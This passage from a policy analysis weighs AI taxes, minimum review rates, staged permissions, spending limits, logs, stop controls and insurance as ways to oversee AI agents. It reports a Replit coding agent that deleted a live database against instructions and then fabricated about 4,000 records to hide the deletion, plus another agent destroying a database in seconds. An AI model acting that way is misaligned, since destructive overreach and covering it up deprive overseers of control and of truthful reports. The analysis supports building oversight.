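Another objection is that a fixed tax may be wrong for the economy that AI produces. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, find that a tax designed for a world where AI replaces workers does large damage if AI makes them more productive, and vice versa. They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. This protects against designing the tax for the wrong outcome, but a fall in wages unrelated to AI, such as one caused by higher energy prices, could also trigger the tax. A subsidy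 triggered by rising wages would encourage firms to use more agents just as reviewers were becoming more expensive.

Opponents of any special tax on AI argue that ordinary taxes are enough. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu prefers a shift towards taxing consumption, together with changes to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law for American states, would prohibit taxes that single out AI computing, development or deployment. This prohibition makes sense for taxes meant to raise revenue, because a dollar of profit from AI is worth the same as any other. But it could block a charge on unreviewed high-risk actions, unless the charge also covered comparable technologies.

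For safety, the main objection to a token tax is that it treats all uses alike. Someone who translates a letter pays the same rate as an insurer whose agent cancels policies without review. The insurer may pay less tax in total, because a cancellation can take very few tokens. A low rate will stop few safe uses, as supporters can point out, but also few dangerous ones.

A better reply is to spend the tax revenue on safety. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that lawmakers should reserve the revenue for particular purposes if they want it to reach the people AI affects, and cites California's 2016 tobacco tax, part of which pays for prevention in schools. For every million of the clothes shop's riskier refunds, a 3% tax on the agent's running cost would raise about $6,000, while a 20-cent subsidy for each check would cost about $89,000. The revenue would achieve more if the government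 spent it on checking tools that many firms could share.

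## Review requirements, staged permissions and insurance

Governments and insurers can also influence how firms use agents without changing the price of agents or reviewers. They can require people to check certain actions, restrict an agent until it has a good record, limit the damage it can do, or make the firm insure against that damage. Few of these measures apply to AI agents yet, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and earlier technologies.

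### Minimum review rates

A minimum review rate requires a firm to have a person check a set share of an agent's actions before they take effect. It directly caps the unreviewed share, *a*, but how much harm it prevents depends on which actions people check.

Suppose the home insurer's agent cancels policies, refunds premiums and changes customers' addresses. It gets one in 200 of each type of action wrong, and the average mistake costs $500 for a cancellation, $100 for a refund and $20 for an address change. Each review takes two minutes, costs $1 and catches any mistake. The reviewers have ten hours a day in total, so they can check 300 actions a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that one mistake does not cause others.

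| Action | Number per day | Expected harm each | Checks if uniform | Checks if riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a policy | 100 | $2.50 | 30 | 100 |
| Refund a premium | 300 | $0.50 | 90 | 200 |
| Change an address | 600 | $0.10 | 180 | 0 |
| Harm prevented per day | | | $138 | $350 |

The same ten hours prevent two and a half times as much harm when reviewers start with the riskiest actions.

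A careful insurer that paid for all the harm would check every cancellation and nothing else, because checking a refund costs $1 and prevents only 50 cents of harm. Requiring it to check every cancellation would therefore add nothing to its costs, but requiring it to check 30% of all actions would add 200 checks a day, which would cost $200 and prevent at most another $100 of harm.

The general rule is also easier to evade. An insurer that bears little of the harm could meet the 30% target by checking 300 address changes a day, which would prevent $30 of harm. A separate minimum for each type of action would stop this, though the insurer might then relabel cancellations as another type of action or have a clerk approve them without reading them.

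*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) treats review as a scarce resource, because time spent reviewing work the agent does reliably can't be spent on work it does badly. In the paper's simulations, sending work to the right reviewer and prioritising some tasks raised a quality score from 0.545 to 0.579, where 1 is perfect. Prioritising gives almost no benefit when the agent is equally reliable at everything.

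But the paper does not weight errors by the damage they do. The home insurer's agent is equally reliable at all three jobs, so the paper's method would not give cancellations priority, although they account for more than half of the harm. The paper's general principle is more useful than its priority formula, which the paper describes as favouring uncertain work but which gives the highest priority to tasks that the agent nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

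Azevedo also calculates how much review a quality target requires:

share to check = (target accuracy − agent's accuracy) / (agent's error rate × share of errors reviewers catch).

The insurer's agent is right 99.5% of the time. If a regulator wanted 99.9% of cancellations to be right, reviewers who caught 90% of mistakes would have to check 89% of cancellations, and reviewers who caught 80% would have to check them all. If reviewers caught fewer, even checking every cancellation would not meet the target. A rule that sets a minimum review rate therefore also needs to include a test of the reviewers. Firms could plant known mistakes among the cases, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

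A firm using risk-based review may misjudge which actions are risky. For example, it may treat address changes as low-risk when a fraudster could use one to intercept a payout. In the insurer's case, uniform review would prevent more harm than risk-based review only if address changes caused more than about $1.28 of harm each, nearly 13 times the insurer's estimate. The insurer can guard against such mistakes by choosing 30 of its 300 checks at random from the actions it would otherwise leave unchecked. This would reduce the amount of harm prevented by only about $10 a day and would find a wrong address about once every eight days.

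The best evidence for risk-based review comes from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 records of coding agents at work to compare ways of deciding when to intervene. One rule required review only when the expected saving in insurance claims exceeded the cost of the review. Under this rule, 18.8% of jobs were reviewed, compared with 51.3% under a policy that used a panel of AI models. Both reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to about $3,100.

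The agents' actions were real, but Xu and colleagues estimated the loss from each one based on the action, the type of customer and published incidents, because no insurer had a history of settled claims for agents. They also assumed how much harm a review would prevent. The result shows that targeted review can save a lot of effort if those assumptions hold, but it does not show that targeted review has reduced losses at a real firm.

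### Staged permissions

A firm can also increase an agent's authority in steps. The agent might begin by proposing cancellations for a person to approve, then handle simple cases alone, and later all cases. If it makes too many mistakes, the firm moves it back a step.

California uses staged permissions for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, while the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. In August 2023, the Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24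 October, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Waymo kept its permits and expanded. A later study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected for human drivers. Waymo had an interest in the result, and the study can't show how much the permits contributed to Waymo's safety record. The Cruise case shows that a regulator can withdraw authority within weeks but may depend on the company for an honest account of what happened.

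Permits would be harder to run for AI agents than for driverless cars, because thousands of firms may use agents and their mistakes can be invisible to everyone but the customer. Only a few companies operate driverless cars, and their crashes happen on public roads. A government could probably issue permits only for a few high-stakes uses of agents, leaving firms and insurers to set their own stages of permission for the rest.

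The length of the trial depends on which mistakes it has to rule out. The home insurer would need 299 correct cancellations in a row, or three days' work, to be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one in 100 wrong. An agent that was wrong only once in 200 cancellations would pass this test 22% of the time, so a fair test would use more cases and allow a few mistakes.

Rare, costly mistakes take much longer to rule out. One cancellation in 20,000 leaves a customer with an uninsured $50,000 loss. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, the insurer would need about 60,000 cancellations without such a loss. That would take 600 days, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then. The old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one. Staged permissions therefore catch common mistakes well but need other safeguards against rare ones.

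For a careful firm, the main drawback is the delay. In the original clothes shop, checking every refund costs 27 cents more per refund than the cheapest policy, or about $80 over 299 refunds. With a 600-day trial, however, a firm could lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

Firms could evade the rule by giving the agent easy cases during the trial, or by switching to a cheaper model afterwards. Reviewers can also hide an agent's mistakes by correcting them, which Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its mistakes, 90% of the finished work is right. A firm that judged the agent by the finished work would give it more authority because the reviewers were good, and might then remove the reviewers. The record should count all the agent's mistakes, including those that reviewers corrected.

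### Limits, logs and stopping an agent

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can move in one payment, for one customer or in one day. Suppose a fraudster tricks the clothes shop's agent into paying false claims of $80 at its full speed of 500 an hour. Without a limit, the shop would lose $40,000 an hour. A daily limit could hold the loss to $5,000 a day, but some honest customers would have to wait on busy days. The limit has to apply to the total as well as to single payments, or someone could split a large claim into several small ones.

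Such limits mainly protect the firm's own money, so most firms already have reason to set them. They do not help a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses.

Businesses can also make an agent's actions easier to undo. Holding a refund for a day costs the shop almost nothing and gives it time to notice fraud. Delaying the cancellation of an insurance policy costs more. If home insurance costs $1,200 a year, two extra weeks of cover are worth about $46 per policy, far more than the $1 it costs to check the decision first.

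Whether an action could be undone mattered most in Xu and colleagues' risk score, partly because they multiply everything else by irreversibility. The approach is still sensible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would mean checking about eight in every 1,000.

Activity logs record what an agent did, what information it used and who approved the action. They can help a victim prove a claim, which raises the firm's share of the harm, *s*. They also let a regulator or insurer see how much review took place. Storing logs is cheap, but they don't prevent mistakes, and they can contain private information that the firm then has to protect.

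An agent must not be able to alter its own log. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent made by the company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then created about 4,000 fake records to cover up the deletion.

Being able to stop an agent partway through a task matters most when losses build up over time. If the shop loses $40,000 an hour to fraud, stopping its agent a minute after the fraud begins would limit the loss to about $670. But a person or monitoring system has to notice the problem first, and a stop button is useless against very fast damage. Xu and colleagues cite an incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent destroyed a live database in nine seconds. Stopping halfway can also cause problems, for example if the agent has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment.

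Financial markets offer the clearest precedent, though it involves older software. In August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. US rules already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight's controls inadequate, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty. The case suggests that limits and stop controls are worth having, and that regulators should test them before an accident.

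### How insurance could reward oversight

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to check an agent's work, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. In the earlier example, an uninsured clothes shop that pays for all the harm from its riskier refunds leaves a third of them unchecked, at a cost of 92 cents each.

Now suppose an insurer covers every loss for a fixed premium. Checking then saves money only for the insurer, so the shop stops checking, which economists call moral hazard. Expected losses rise to $1.25 per refund, and the insurer has to charge at least that much. Making the shop pay half of each loss would not help in this example, because checking nothing would still be the shop's cheapest option.

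If the premium instead depends on the share of refunds that go unreviewed, the shop again has reason to check two-thirds of them. An insurer could also refuse to pay when a firm has skipped a required check. Both approaches need reliable logs. An insurer that relies on an annual questionnaire may end up rewarding firms for describing their oversight well.

Xu and colleagues simulated what happens when an insurer charges every user of the same AI product the same price. Customers with low-risk uses overpaid and left, which raised the price for everyone who remained. Pricing each job from a record of the agent's actions reduced the average error in the premium from $17,700 to $569, but the worst losses fell only when the system also triggered checks. However, customers in the simulation could not respond to a higher premium by adding review, which is the main way that risk-based premiums are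 supposed to make agents safer.

Insurers also need data on how often agents cause losses and how large the losses are. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents and claims. They point to a project in which American anaesthesiologists used insurers' closed malpractice claims to develop safer practices, after which premiums fell. They also want insurers to price agents partly on current test results, because agents change faster than claims data accumulate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the shortage of data is real and has also limited independent research.

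Even with good data, an insurer could face claims from many firms at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer will usually pay about $10 million and rarely much more than $12 million. If they all come from the same fault in a shared model, the average payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

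### Exclusions and the policies now on sale

Many ordinary business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. The premium usually does not depend on how closely a firm supervises its agents, so silent cover, like the fixed premium in the clothes shop, can encourage firms to check their agents less.

Some insurers are now removing coverage for losses involving generative AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The other two exclude only some of these losses (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions cover.

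The ISO forms matter less for refunds and cancellations, because general liability insurance seldom covers purely financial losses. An exclusion written by the insurer Berkley could matter more. It applies to policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. The exclusion's definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026), is broad enough to include almost any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

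It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many had adopted them, and no leading court case had settled what they mean. A think-tank report in September found that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said that many firms had lost cover without realising it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Both claims could be true, because a firm's cover can change at its annual renewal while most policies stay the same.

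Insurance exclusions are likely to affect large and small firms differently. A large firm can negotiate narrower wording, buy specialist cover or pay for losses itself, which gives it more reason to supervise its agents. A small firm is more likely to accept standard wording, and one large claim could bankrupt it and leave its customers unpaid.

Specialist policies are becoming available. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of AI liability cover per organisation, backed by Lloyd's of London. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) lists Munich Re and AXA XL among the other sellers of AI cover. AIUC combines insurance with a technical standard and independent audits, and bases its prices on how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a firm's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk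 (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026).

The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for small American firms that specifically covers AI agents, available from 1 January 2027 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*). It covers the firm's own losses and claims by others, including when an agent acts without required approval or exceeds a spending limit. Bacudo (2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*) reports that Cowbell considers how a firm monitors its agents, how much authority it gives them and what controls it uses.

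These are the right things to ask about, but neither report gives the size of the premium discount for more review. If the discount is small, a policy that covers unapproved actions could make firms less careful about approval. No known study has tested whether any of these policies reduces the harm agents do.

### The case for compulsory cover

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, much as drivers must carry motor insurance. It argues mainly that victims should receive compensation even if the firm responsible cannot pay. Some of its authors work for a Japanese insurance group, which could gain business from such a rule.

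Compulsory insurance could also make firms more careful. The company with $1 million in assets, described earlier, expected to lose only $1,000 from an agent whose expected harm was $10,000. An insurer covering all of the harm would charge at least $10,000, so the company would have to take the full amount into account. But it would have reason to reduce the risk only if doing so lowered its premium.

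The precedent of motor insurance also shows a risk of compulsory cover. Cohen and Dehejia, cited earlier on no-fault laws, also found that wider insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths in the United States between 1970 and 1998, which they attributed to moral hazard. Compulsory cover may therefore compensate more victims but also increase their number, unless insurers can observe and reward careful behaviour.

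The main objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers cannot price rare, very large losses. If an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is $1 million. Ten years without a disaster would be very likely in either case, so such a record would barely help an insurer tell which estimate was right. If no insurer offered cover, requiring insurance would amount to banning the system.

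This objection is strongest for the developers of the most powerful models. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger losses would need government support, perhaps with a shared fund that developers pay into. Weil and colleagues suggest larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Most losses from a home insurer's cancellations or a shop's refunds are small and frequent enough for insurers to price, except when one fault affects many firms at once. A legal minimum for cover, with a fixed upper limit, would therefore be more practical than unlimited cover.

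### What state laws require of frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

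None of these laws limits how much an ordinary firm may delegate to an agent. They could make delegation safer indirectly, if developers build safer models or publish information that helps deployers and insurers estimate *h*. But they focus on much larger dangers than a wrongly cancelled policy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The reports developers must file will therefore contain little of the everyday loss data insurers need.

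### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it targets | Cost to safe uses | Ease of enforcement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same review rate for all actions | Unreviewed share | High | Low, as firms can check only easy cases | Weak |
| Review of high-stakes actions | Unreviewed share where mistakes do most harm | Low | Moderate, with good logs | Simulations only |
| Staged permissions | Agents without a safety record | Moderate, mainly delay | Moderate for a few licensed uses, low elsewhere | Some from driverless cars |
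| Spending limits and delays | Size of a loss | Low for payments, sometimes high for delays | High | Individual cases |
| Logs and stop controls | Hidden mistakes and growing losses | Low | High, if regulators test them | Individual cases |
| Insurance priced by oversight | Harm the firm would otherwise ignore | Low to moderate | Depends on insurers' access to logs | Simulations only |
| Compulsory insurance | Firms that cannot pay for harm | Moderate, or very high if no insurer offers cover | High | Mixed, from motor insurance |
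| Laws on frontier developers | Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Low for deployers | Moderate, as few companies are covered | Too early to judge |
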